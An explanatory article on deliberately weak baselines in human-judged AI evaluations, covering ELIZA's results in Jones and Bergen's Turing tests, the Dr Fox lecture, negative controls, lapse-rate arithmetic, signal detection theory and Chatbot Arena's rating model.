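# Deliberately weak baselines in human-judged evaluations of AI

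## What is a deliberately weak baseline, and why include one?

Many evaluations of AI systems rely on human judgment. People chat with a program and decide whether it was a person, pick the better of two answers, or rate a summary out of seven. A deliberately weak baseline is a system or condition that experimenters add to such an evaluation because they already know it is poor. It may be a chatbot decades out of date, a real answer with errors planted in it, or a person working without the AI help under study.

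Researchers include a weak baseline because a high rating may mean either that the system is good or that the judges are inattentive, credulous or easily swayed. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, call this ambiguity a central challenge for interpreting the Turing test, in which a human judge holds a text conversation and then decides whether the other party was a person or a machine. So they had some of their judges talk to ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If judges recognize ELIZA as a machine but mistake a newer program for a person, the newer program must be doing something that ELIZA does not.

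In one kind of human-judged evaluation, people called *raters* (usually *judges* in debates and Turing tests) see two answers to the same question, from systems A and B, and pick the better one. The *win rate* of A is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer it, so 60 wins in 100 comparisons is 60%. The *chance level* is the score that guessing would produce, which is 50% here and would be 25% with four answers to choose from. A *baseline* is any system or condition, such as last year's version of A, whose score is compared with the score of interest.

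*Random error* in raters' judgments has no consistent direction, as when a tired rater accidentally clicks on the left-hand answer and an hour later on the right-hand one. *Systematic bias* pushes scores in a consistent direction, as when raters who like long answers give every wordy system a higher score. The US Food and Drug Administration's guideline *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) similarly defines bias as a systematic tendency of a trial to make the estimated effect deviate from the true one. Hiring more raters averages out the accidental clicks but doesn't reduce the preference for length. However, Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025) point out in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* that inattentive participants pull the measured effect in a survey experiment towards zero. In a two-way vote, their careless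 clicks pull every win rate towards 50%, so a much better system looks only slightly better.

### Checking the raters and setting the bar

A weak baseline can serve as a *rater check*, which tests whether the raters can tell bad outputs from good ones, or as a *comparator*, which a new method must beat.

In an invented example, a company has built a program that summarises news articles. It shows raters 400 pairs of summaries, each pairing the new program's summary with three sentences drawn at random from the article. Raters prefer the new program's summary 380 times, a win rate of 95%. The random sentences work very well as a check on the raters, since people who clicked without reading would have chosen the new program about 200 times. But they are close to useless as a comparator, because the company's old summariser might also beat them 95% of the time. When the company pairs the new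 program with the old one, the new one wins 208 times out of 400, or 52%, so an advertisement quoting the 95% would be accurate but misleading.

The old summariser has the opposite profile. It is the right comparator and a bad rater check, since a win rate of 52% could mean that the two programs are about equally good or that nobody read the summaries. With the 95% beside it, the idea that nobody read them becomes untenable. (Raters who can spot random sentences may of course still miss a wrong date.)

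One solution is to use a separate baseline for each job. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, does this, although its scores do not come from human verdicts. Each task has a manually written naive entry with "zero taste", which any non-trivial entry should beat. The serious comparison is with human researchers. At least two experts, from a pool of 24, attempt each task, and their best attempt becomes the standard. An experimenter who has only a naive baseline and treats it as the standard will make a new method look better than it is, a complaint that also recurs in research on AI debate.

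### The kinds in use

The crudest weak baseline is trivial or constant output, such as the same canned paragraph for every question or no output at all. Raters who mark it highly are either not paying attention or believing what they have been told about it. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, in which people solved word puzzles and some were led to believe that an adaptive AI was supporting them, though there was none. Those who believed this expected to perform better, and they still expected this after using the interface. An evaluation that asks people how much an assistant helped them would therefore benefit from including an assistant that does nothing.

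An outdated system such as ELIZA is a better test of how credulous judges are, because it can carry on a conversation, but does so badly. A judge who mistakes it for a person has had ample opportunity to notice that it is a machine.

A *degraded copy* is a real output that the experimenters have damaged by a known procedure, such as deleting every third sentence or reversing a conclusion, so that it must be worse than the original. Because the damage leaves the style intact, a degraded copy can help find raters who reward fluent style and skim the content. *EduPanel* (2026) applies a similar idea to people who rate with AI assistance. Twelve experts from universities in Taiwan scored teaching videos, first blind and then with an AI's scores visible. For up to three of the ten dimensions in each video, the researchers had replaced the AI's score with one at least two points too high or too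 low. They told the experts to verify the AI's scores and not copy them, but did not mention the tampering. Because each expert had already scored the video blind, the researchers could see whether the expert's scores moved towards the planted ones.

Detecting drift requires a *frozen reference*, an unchanged system that people judge repeatedly over time. If the same chatbot averages 5.5 out of 7 in January and 4.8 in June, something other than the chatbot has changed. Perhaps the raters have grown used to better systems, or the company has recruited different raters.

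Sometimes the weak baseline is a judge working without assistance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the general design, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without access to AI and measure the difference in outcomes. In human-judged evaluations, the unassisted group shows how much the judges already know. If they answer at chance level, they have little knowledge of their own to check what an AI tells them. If they already get 95% right, an AI can add very little to their accuracy.

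### The negative control

Laboratory scientists have long used the same method, which they call a *negative control*. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a condition that leaves out or neutralises the key ingredient. Any effect that still appears must come from something else.

Hunter and colleagues give the example of a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a structure that shields them from antibiotics. Some wells on the test plate receive no compound, so biofilm should grow there. Others receive an antibiotic that reliably prevents biofilm (a *positive control*), so none should grow. If either set of wells gives an unexpected result, the results for the new compounds may be worthless. Hunter and colleagues also describe a study of how brain stimulation affects motor learning, which included healthy people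 who received no intervention and were not expected to change. Some of these people's response accuracy changed significantly anyway, so any change in accuracy among the stimulated participants called for caution.

A negative control leaves out the ingredient being tested, which in an evaluation of AI is the quality of the answer. If raters score each answer separately, a high score for an answer without merit must come from the raters or the conditions, as with a negative control. In a head-to-head vote, the weak baseline works more like a positive control, because the two answers certainly differ in quality and the only uncertainty is whether raters notice. Scientists use both labels loosely. Hunter and colleagues complain about this and prefer to separate the control *group*, which is compared with a treatment to measure the treatment's effect, from the experimental *control*, a condition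 with an expected result that is used to detect flaws in the experiment. This is very nearly the distinction between a comparator and a rater check.

Drug regulators have long dealt with the problem that the 52% summariser illustrates. A new drug may perform about as well as an established one because both work, or because the trial was too insensitive to detect a difference. The FDA guideline therefore accepts such a result as evidence that the new drug works only if the trial could have distinguished effective treatments from less effective or ineffective ones. This ability is called *assay sensitivity*, a term highlighted in a summary of the guideline by EFSPI (2024), a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry. A rater check tests whether a group of raters has the same ability.

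In epidemiology, Bots and colleagues require a negative control to share the bias it is meant to detect, and the same condition applies to a weak baseline. Raters who reject a blank page may still be swayed by confident prose, and the experiment would not reveal this because a blank page has no style. To test for that weakness, the baseline has to be confidently written and wrong.

Even a well-chosen control can mislead. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* (2023) warns that a near-zero result can come from two opposing biases that cancel out, and that an alarming result can come from a bias other than the suspected one. For example, raters who favor fluent writing but dislike long answers might give a long, fluent, empty answer a low mark that hides both biases.

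### The Dr Fox lecture

The best-known demonstration that people can rate empty content highly comes from education. In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published an experiment in which an actor, as Dr Myron L. Fox, lectured on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) reports that the talk consisted of double talk, false logic, contradictions, irrelevant humour and meaningless references, and that the actor had an impressive but fictitious biography. On each of three occasions he spoke for an hour and took questions for half an hour. His audiences totalled 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators.

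The audience then filled in a questionnaire. Knight reports in *The Dr. Fox Effect* that favourable answers outnumbered unfavourable ones in each of the three groups, and nobody recognised the lecture as nonsense. More than 90% of the listeners said it had stimulated their thinking. The experimenters concluded that satisfaction with a lecture may reflect little more than an illusion of having learned, and critics of student evaluations have cited the experiment ever since.

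The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It had no control group in which a comparable audience rated a sound lecture on the same form, so it can't show whether the listeners would have rated real content above the fake, which is the purpose of a rater check. Walker, in an *Editorial* for the journal *ergo*, also observes that the listeners could, and probably should, have answered most of the questions favourably. One question was whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, and the actor had been told to be engaging. None was about whether the listener had understood the lecture. Some of the written comments, quoted in the forum thread *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, do hint at confusion, such as one listener's complaint that the presentation was too intellectual.

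Later experiments varied content and delivery separately, which is far more informative. In one whose abstract Discover reprinted, 207 students watched lectures with more or less content and more or less "seduction", rated them, and took a 26-item test. Those who had seen more content did better on the test. Their ratings, though, reflected the amount of content only when the delivery was dull. With a seductive speaker, thin and full lectures got similar ratings. The same students would have passed a rater check built on a dull empty lecture and failed one built on a lively empty lecture. (Lively delivery also raised test scores, so the students were not simply wrong to like it.)

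Difficult writing may impress people, as charm can. Armstrong rewrote the concluding sections of four management papers to make them easier or harder to read without changing the content, then asked 32 faculty members to rate the competence of the research. They rated all four easier versions lower than the originals. Armstrong considered this only modest support because there were so few raters and passages.

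Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to several samples of students, who rated it favourably every time. The ratings stayed favourable when the researchers reversed the wording of the questions. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, recounts that the same happened when they dropped the introduction of Dr Fox as a world expert or used a class that had studied game theory. But when Peer and Babad asked the students directly whether they had learned anything, almost all said no. The 1973 questionnaire had no item on which its audience could have said so.

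## How often do judges take a 1960s chatbot for a person?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA in 1966. The program scans each message for keywords, picks a reply template for the keyword it finds, and fills the blank with the user's words, changing "I" to "you" and "my" to "your". It has no model of what the conversation is about. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist. Someone who types "I am worried about my exam" might get "How long have you been worried about your exam?", and a message with no keyword gets a stock line such as "Please go on".

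Weizenbaum found that many users credited ELIZA with understanding and empathy. Researchers now call this tendency to see a mind in a simple program the *ELIZA effect*. Critics of the Turing test have long cited it as evidence that people are too easily fooled for the test to prove much. Yet Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?*, knew of no earlier systematic attempt to measure how ELIZA does in such a test. In that study and two later ones, judges took ELIZA for a person in 17% to 27% of games.

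### Two-party and three-party tests

In the version of the Turing test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with two *witnesses*, a human and a machine. Both try to convince the judge that they are human, and the judge decides which one is. Many experimenters use a simpler two-party version, which needs fewer people online at once. The judge talks to a single witness and decides whether it is a person or a machine.

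Scores from three-party and two-party tests mean different things. In a three-party test, every game the machine wins is one a human loses, so guessing produces a win rate of 50%. In a two-party test, a judge can call every witness human or every witness a machine, depending on how trusting the judge is, so a machine's *pass rate*, the share of games in which judges call it human, is hard to interpret without the pass rate of real people. The three-party test is also easier for the judge, who can compare the machine with a real person side by side.

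Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to tell whether an AI passed because it imitated people well or because the judges were credulous. *Human or Not?*, an online game that Daniel Jannai and colleagues ran in 2023, had no such baseline. Its players talked for two minutes to a person or a language model, and they recognised bots only 60% of the time. Jones and Bergen objected that the bots' pass rate of about 40% may have been due to inattentive or negligent players.

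### The public online test

Jones and Bergen's first study was a two-party test on a public website. They recruited unpaid volunteers through social media and gave them up to five minutes with each witness. The machine witnesses were ELIZA and 25 variants of two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The variants differed mainly in their *prompts*, the written instructions on how to behave.

The preprint analysed 1,405 games. Judges called real people human in 63% of games, the best GPT-4 variant in 41% and ELIZA in 27%. ELIZA scored higher than several GPT-4 variants and every GPT-3.5 variant, the best of which reached 14%. At the time, GPT-3.5 powered the free version of ChatGPT, and The Independent's *ChatGPT beaten by 1960s computer program in Turing test study* treated the result as a defeat for ChatGPT, which one researcher called embarrassing for OpenAI. The comparison rested on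 very few games, with GPT-3.5 passing in 3 out of 21 and ELIZA in 16 out of 60.

The figures changed once more people had played. In the published version of *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges took ELIZA for a person 22% of the time, compared with 20% for the best GPT-3.5 variant, 49.7% for the best GPT-4 variant and 66% for humans. ELIZA's lead over GPT-3.5 had shrunk from thirteen points to two. In the preprint, neither knowledge of language models nor the number of games played predicted a judge's accuracy, but in the published version both were associated with better detection of AI.

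ELIZA's score also casts doubt on a popular pass mark. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Some later writers took this as a standard, under which a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges. In the preprint, ELIZA, which works by matching keywords, came within three percentage points of that mark.

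### The controlled two-party test

The website's visitors chose to take part and could play as often as they liked. Some human witnesses pretended to be machines for fun. For the controlled experiment of 2024, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and randomly divided them into five groups. One group served as human witnesses. Each person in the other four groups had one conversation of up to five minutes with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a human, and then judged whether that witness was human.

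Both language models received a version of the prompt that had worked best on the website. Its instructions were to play a terse young person who uses slang, makes occasional spelling mistakes and does not take the game very seriously.

Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. GPT-3.5 had barely matched ELIZA in the website study, but here it passed more than twice as often as ELIZA. Jones and Bergen had changed both GPT-3.5's instructions and the pool of judges, so it is unclear how much each change contributed, but ELIZA's rate was the same 22% as in the published version of the website study.

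Before collecting the data, Jones and Bergen decided that GPT-4 would count as passing if its pass rate was not significantly below 50% and ELIZA's was significantly below 50%. The second condition is a rater check, which they call a *manipulation check*. ELIZA met it easily, with a plausible range (a 95% credible interval) of 15% to 31%, against 44% to 63% for GPT-4. Judges who took GPT-4 for a person also said they were 73% sure on average, which suggests that they were not guessing.

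The title, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, overstates these results. Real people passed significantly more often than GPT-4, so the judges as a group could distinguish the two to some extent. They were at chance only in deciding whether GPT-4 was a machine. In the version published in 2025, Jones and Bergen wrote that a system had passed "on some interpretations". They also added a replication with undergraduates, in which GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, used the same prompt and passed in 77% of games, compared with 71% for the human witnesses.

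A sceptic could still say that ELIZA is too easy to spot. Jones and Bergen conceded that one could always ask for a harder baseline.

### The three-party test

In their third study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) returned to Turing's original format. They posted it in 2025, and *PNAS* published it in May 2026. In earlier three-party tests, judges had identified older language models as machines more than 90% of the time.

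The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific. Each played eight five-minute rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. The machines were ELIZA and three language models: GPT-4o, OpenAI's newer GPT-4.5, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. A basic prompt told the models they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge they were human. It also included recent news and details of the game. A longer *persona* prompt also told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

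Each judge played four rounds, one of them against a control, which was either ELIZA or GPT-4o with the basic prompt. Judges therefore met ELIZA at most once, and many never did, so the check applies to the judges as a group, not to each one. The win rates over 1,023 games were as follows.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 185 of 254 (73%) |
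| LLaMa with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 139 of 247 (56%) |
| LLaMa, basic prompt | 26.4% | 47.1% | 47 of 123 (38%) |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 27.7% | 42.1% | 50 of 141 (35%) |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 31 of 133 (23%) |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 16.7% | 25.4% | 27 of 125 (22%) |

(Jones and Bergen give the overall figures for GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt and for GPT-4o as 36% and 21%.)

Jones and Bergen wanted to show a null result, or a finding of no difference: that judges could not tell the persona-prompted models from people. If every judge had guessed at random, LLaMa would have won about half its games and appeared to pass, but ELIZA would also have won about half, or some 66 of its 133 games. ELIZA won 31, which was significantly below chance in both groups of participants.

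The ELIZA baseline matters more for interpreting LLaMa's result than GPT-4.5's. Random guessing does not plausibly explain GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% over 254 games, so the judges must have noticed something about it that they took as a sign of humanity. LLaMa's 45% win rate among the undergraduates is a null result, so it does not by itself show that they were doing more than guessing. ELIZA's result shows that the undergraduates could spot a very poor imitation, but not that they would have noticed a slight flaw, and LLaMa's 108 games with them are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell LLaMa from a person.

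A score well above 50% raises a different problem. According to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), the logic of the test implies that a machine should never outperform humans, so its best possible score is 50%. Judges who pick GPT-4.5 over a person 73% of the time can evidently tell the two apart but are attaching the wrong labels, since they would be right 73% of the time if they reversed all their verdicts. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so if two real people competed as witnesses, one might regularly win. This is a good answer if passing means being taken for a person, but it is less convincing if passing means being indistinguishable from one, which is how Jones and Bergen describe the logic of the test.

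### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Judges might be better at identifying the machine if they had more than five minutes, so Jones and Bergen repeated the three-party test with fifteen-minute games. The 205 participants, recruited through Prolific, played 396 games and could not stop early. A typical conversation with one witness ran to 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then.

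With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%. ELIZA won 16 of 95, or 17%. The extra time did not enable judges to identify the language models. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant, so the evidence that it outperformed people was much weaker than it had been for GPT-4.5.

ELIZA's 17% is lower than the 27% it had scored with Prolific participants in five-minute games. The drop could easily be chance, since one study had 95 games and the other 73, though a program with a small stock of replies would plausibly do worse in a long conversation. Within the five-minute studies, judges were less accurate about ELIZA in longer games, probably because games could end early and judges who recognized ELIZA as a program at once gave their verdict and left.

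### Too rude to be a machine

A weak baseline should come last, but ELIZA often didn't. It beat GPT-3.5 in the preprint of the website study and scored about the same as GPT-4o in the three-party test. GPT-4.5 without its persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants.

Some of this comes from the prompts. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the university's announcement of the three-party study, describes GPT-4o and ELIZA together as older baseline models. But GPT-4o's age does not explain its result, since the same model passed in 77% of two-party games when it had a persona. The two formats are not strictly comparable, but GPT-4.5 scored 35% without a persona and 73% with one in a single study. The weakness of the GPT-4o baseline therefore lies more in its basic prompt than in the model, and the comparison with ELIZA indicates very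 little about which program is more capable.

The rest of the explanation is what judges expect of a machine. By 2023 many people knew how ChatGPT writes, and Jones and Bergen point out that ELIZA, unlike ChatGPT, is not helpful, friendly or wordy. Its replies are so noncommittal that they never reveal it as a machine through a wrong fact or obscure knowledge. Some judges reported that ELIZA was "too bad" to be a current AI and was more likely an uncooperative person. This was a sensible thought because some human witnesses on the website really were acting silly on purpose.

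Judges in the three-party test reasoned in similar ways. One chose ELIZA because "they were sarcastic", and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Both judges noticed ELIZA's faults but wrongly took them as signs of a person, because they expected a machine to be polite and competent.

Weizenbaum's users found ELIZA understanding, whereas these judges found it unpleasant and took that as a sign that it was human. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA in their controlled 2024 study partly to measure the ELIZA effect, but its score also includes verdicts from judges who were not charmed by it and from any who clicked at random.

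In the three-party format, a judge who picks ELIZA as the human must also label a real person a machine. Judges in the two-party test of 2024 mistook a third of the human witnesses for machines. When the three-party test paired ELIZA with a person who came across that way, some judges may have chosen ELIZA because the human seemed even more artificial.

Because ELIZA's code stays the same, changes in its score could reflect changes in people's ideas about AI. If judges come to expect more polished machines, ELIZA's clumsy, evasive answers should seem increasingly human. No such rise is visible so far, but the studies used different participants and formats, which would obscure all but a large shift.

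### What critics make of the 23%

Critics such as Keith Gunderson, who wrote about the imitation game in 1964, have argued that the test is too easy because superficial systems can fool human judges. Judges took ELIZA for a person in 23% of their verdicts, which Jones and Bergen call a partial confirmation of this criticism. They accept that some of their judges may have been gullible or inattentive. If so, the same failings presumably helped the language models too.

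They reply that many of the judges who chose ELIZA did so because it didn't match their expectations of an AI system. In their view, the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of people and machines. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It's Human 73% of Exchanges*, Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly wrote in *Science* that the Turing test reflects human assumptions more than it measures intelligence.

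If this reply is right, the judges were paying attention, but the test is a weaker measure of intelligence, since a program can evidently gain votes by being rude. It is also unclear how many of the 31 votes for ELIZA came from such reasoning, because Jones and Bergen write only of "many" participants and quote examples. A judge who had guessed could still have typed a reason, and some judges' entries, such as "can just tell", fit a guess as well as an intuition.

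## What can the baseline's score tell us about the raters?

Nobody knows how many of ELIZA's 31 votes in the three-party Turing test were guesses, but some simple algebra limits the number. Suppose judges give a share L of their verdicts as if by flipping a coin, without regard to what they have read. L is the *lapse rate*. The other verdicts are considered ones, and in a proportion e of these the judge wrongly picks the weak baseline. The coin picks the baseline half the time, so the baseline's win rate w is

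w = L/2 + (1 − L)e

Considered verdicts cannot lower the baseline's score, so w is at least L/2. When w is below one half, L is therefore at most 2w.

ELIZA won 31 of 133 games, or 23.3%. Judges who guess at random would pick ELIZA about half the time, so at most 62 verdicts, or 47%, were guesses. This limit assumes that judges got the other 71 games right. With only 133 games, the 95% confidence interval for ELIZA's win rate runs from about 17% to 31%. Doubling the upper end gives a more cautious limit of 62%.

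The limit is not an estimate. Each row of this table fits ELIZA's score equally well.

| Share of guesses (L) | ELIZA's votes from guesses | ELIZA's votes from considered verdicts | Error rate in considered verdicts (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 31 of 133 | 23% |
| 20% | 13 | 18 of 106 | 17% |
| 30% | 20 | 11 of 93 | 12% |
| 47% | 31 | 0 of 71 | 0% |

In the top row, every judge paid attention and almost a quarter mistook a program from the 1960s for a human. In the bottom row, no attentive judge was fooled, but nearly half the verdicts were guesses. A single baseline score can't determine both the share of verdicts that were guesses and the share of attentive judges who were fooled. Jones and Bergen's manipulation check therefore rules out that all the verdicts were guesses, but not that two in five were.

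A lower baseline score puts a tighter limit on the share of verdicts that were guesses. The undergraduates chose ELIZA in 18% of their games, so at most 37% of their verdicts were guesses, compared with at most 55% for the Prolific participants.

Judges' confidence and stated reasons provide evidence that the score does not. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the preprint of the three-party study, includes a game in which the judge was 87% confident that ELIZA was the human. The judge's reason was "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile", apparently a comment on the other witness, who was a real human. This judge was hardly guessing at random, so e is not zero. However, in the two-party test of 2024, Jones and Bergen found that judges who were more confident about ELIZA were more often right. That would happen if some of the mistakes were guesses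 by people who knew they were guessing, although honest uncertainty would produce the same pattern.

### Catch trials

Psychologists who study perception face the same problem. *Psychophysical measurements in children* (Witton, Talcott and Henning, 2017) discusses experiments in which a child hears two sounds and says, for example, which was higher. Children's attention wanders, so experimenters mix in *catch trials*, in which the difference is so large that any child who is listening should get it right. A child who lapses on 5% of trials will still guess half of those correctly, so accuracy on the easiest trials levels off at 97.5%.

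*Psychophysics with children* (Manning, Jones and colleagues, 2018) used the same arithmetic with adults and children aged six to nine, who judged which of two patterns of dots moved faster. Most comparisons were difficult, but the catch trials were easy, with one pattern moving at 8 degrees per second and the other at 1.5. Someone who answered randomly on 10% of trials would get 5% of the catch trials wrong, so the experimenters could estimate the lapse rate by doubling that error rate. They called this a coarse measure. Each session had 16 catch trials, so a single mistake implied a lapse rate of 12.5%.

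Doubling gives an estimate here because e is practically zero. ELIZA is a poor catch trial by this standard because an attentive judge might have a reason to choose it. A blank page or a string of random letters would be better.

(Some researchers use "lapse rate" for the errors and not for the guesses. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of vision in mice, defines it as the proportion of incorrect responses that do not depend on the intensity of the light. In a two-choice task, that figure is half as large as L.)

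### How guessing changes the other scores

In this model, guessing also pulls the scores of the systems under test towards 50%. If a system wins a share p of the considered verdicts, its observed win rate is L/2 + (1 − L)p, so guessing multiplies its distance from 50% by 1 − L. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* describes the same effect in perception experiments as a linear compression of the whole performance curve.

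If 30% of verdicts are guesses, a machine that attentive judges take for the human 20% of the time will score 29%. A machine that they take for the human 40% of the time will score 43%, which in a small study might not differ significantly from 50%, so guessing can make a detectable machine look undetectable.

Guessing could have inflated LLaMa's 45% win rate with the undergraduates. ELIZA's score with the same students implies that at most 37% of the verdicts were guesses. If 37% were, LLaMa would have won 43% of the remaining verdicts, so guessing probably made little difference. Sampling error is the larger worry. The confidence interval for LLaMa's observed win rate reaches down to 36%, and correcting that figure for the same amount of guessing gives 28%, which would be a clear failure.

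Guessing cannot explain GPT-4.5's 73%, because it cannot push a score past 50%. If anything, it would have lowered GPT-4.5's score. If 47% of the verdicts were guesses, attentive judges would have had to pick GPT-4.5 over the real person 93% of the time.

A very high score also limits how often the judges could have been guessing. Judges chose the human in only 69 of GPT-4.5's 254 games. Random guesses would have split evenly between the two, so judges guessed in at most 138 games, or 54%. Any lopsided result sets a limit in this way, but a nearly even one, such as the summariser's 52%, sets almost none.

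In *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, Jerdee and Newman (2023) used data on sports and animal dominance to estimate how much luck affects who wins. Their model has the same form as the guessing model. A coin toss decides some share of contests, which they call luck, and relative strength decides the rest. They could not estimate luck precisely where most opponents were evenly matched, as in sports, because a lot of luck and small differences in skill produce similar results. They could estimate it precisely in groups with clear hierarchies, such as captive mice. An evaluation that compares only the best current chatbots resembles the sports data. Adding a much weaker chatbot creates uneven matches, which should make it easier to estimate how often raters guess.

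### Do people guess equally often about every system?

These corrections apply a lapse rate measured on one system to another, which is valid only if people guess equally often about both. Witton and colleagues warn that an easy catch trial may stand out in a run of hard ones and make the participant more attentive. The experimenter would then underestimate how often people lapse on the hard trials.

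A study of rats provides direct evidence that lapse rates can vary. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, trained 17 rats to report whether a series of clicks, flashes or both was faster or slower than 12.5 per second. The rats lapsed on 21% of trials with clicks alone and 17% with flashes alone, but on only 6% with both together. A single lapse rate for all three conditions did not fit the data.

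Pisupati and colleagues tested whether two signals held the rats' attention better than one. They added flashes at a rate so close to the boundary that the flashes gave almost no useful information. These trials were as noticeable as the ordinary combined ones, but the rats lapsed more on them. The researchers concluded that the rats were deliberately trying out the other answer when they were unsure which would earn a reward.

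Raters may guess more when they are unsure. Someone who rejects a nonsensical answer at once may give up on comparing two long, similar answers and pick either one. The weak baseline would then make raters look more careful than they are in the close comparisons that matter most. ELIZA could instead make judges look less careful than they are in those comparisons if its stock replies bored them into carelessness.

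Random assignment solves only part of this problem. The three-party test randomly assigned judges to ELIZA or GPT-4o as a control, which should have spread careless judges evenly between the two. But random assignment could not ensure that each judge was equally careful in every game.

### Sensitivity and bias

The coin-flip model suits tests in which the judge chooses between two witnesses. It suits two-party tests less well, because a careless judge can always answer "machine". ELIZA will never fool that judge, who will therefore pass the rater check perfectly.

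*Signal detection theory* separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to favour one answer. It assumes that the judge forms an impression of how human each witness seems, and answers "human" when that impression exceeds some threshold. The impressions vary between conversations, following one bell curve for people and another for machines. *Sensitivity*, written d′ (d-prime), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. *Response bias*, written c, describes where the judge sets the threshold.

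Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In a Turing test, H is the share of real people whom judges call human and F is the share of machines they call human. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means judges cannot tell people from machines. A negative c means they say "human" readily.

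The two-party test of 2024 gives the following values.

| Witness | Judged human | z | d′ between humans and this witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 67% | 0.44 | |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| ELIZA | 22% | −0.77 | 1.21 |

Judges were about three and a half times as sensitive to the difference between a person and ELIZA as to the difference between a person and GPT-4. (Each percentage comes from about 100 games, so the second decimal place means little.)

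The theory also predicts how often judges would be right if they saw both witnesses side by side. A d′ of 1.21 corresponds to 80% correct and a d′ of 0.34 to 59%. In the later three-party test, judges picked the human over ELIZA in 77% of games, close to the predicted 80% even though the judges were different people.

An invented example shows why the two-party format needs human witnesses. Trusting judges call 90% of people human and 78% of a machine's conversations human. Suspicious judges call 40% of people human and 23% of the same machine's conversations human. Both groups distinguish people from the machine about equally well (d′ is about 0.5), but someone who saw only the machine's pass rates would think the suspicious judges were much more perceptive.

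Bias can also shift without a visible change in accuracy. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether a theme was present in a set of sixteen words. Some worked alone, and others had various forms of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who received the AI's recommendations said "yes" on weaker evidence than people working alone; their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower. Knowing more about the task raised d′ but had no effect on c. Researchers who give raters an AI assistant should therefore test the weak baseline with the assistant on, since raters may apply a different standard without it.

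Raters' standards may also change over time. On the public voting site Chatbot Arena, users can vote that both answers are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) treats these votes, 17% of the total, as a sign that neither answer met the voter's standard. Each model in the analysis stays the same, but these votes became more common. The study attributes to the voters any part of the rise that remains after accounting for changes in prompts, models and the interface.

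Signal detection leaves the original ambiguity in place, because coin flips also reduce d′. If 30% of the verdicts in the 2024 test were coin flips, the attentive judges called 74% of people and 10% of ELIZA's conversations human, and their d′ was 1.9 rather than 1.2. The study of vision in mice describes an older rival, *high-threshold theory*, which attributes response bias to random guessing rather than a movable threshold. A single pair of H and F values is compatible with either account.

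### Arena ratings

Chatbot Arena shows each user two anonymous models' answers to the same question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into a league table with the *Bradley–Terry model*. According to Jerdee and Newman, Ernst Zermelo introduced this model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described it independently in 1952. Each system has a single score, and the difference between two scores fixes how often one should beat the other. If R is the score, the probability that A beats B is

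1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of ten to one.

This is the same curve as in the *Elo system* for rating chess players, which adjusts the scores after every game. Arena used Elo at first. In December 2023, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, announced the change to Bradley–Terry, which gave more stable ratings. Unlike chess players, most of the models do not improve or decline, and Arena has the record of every vote, so it can fit all the scores at once. Arena still rescales the results to look like chess ratings and calls this "purely cosmetic".

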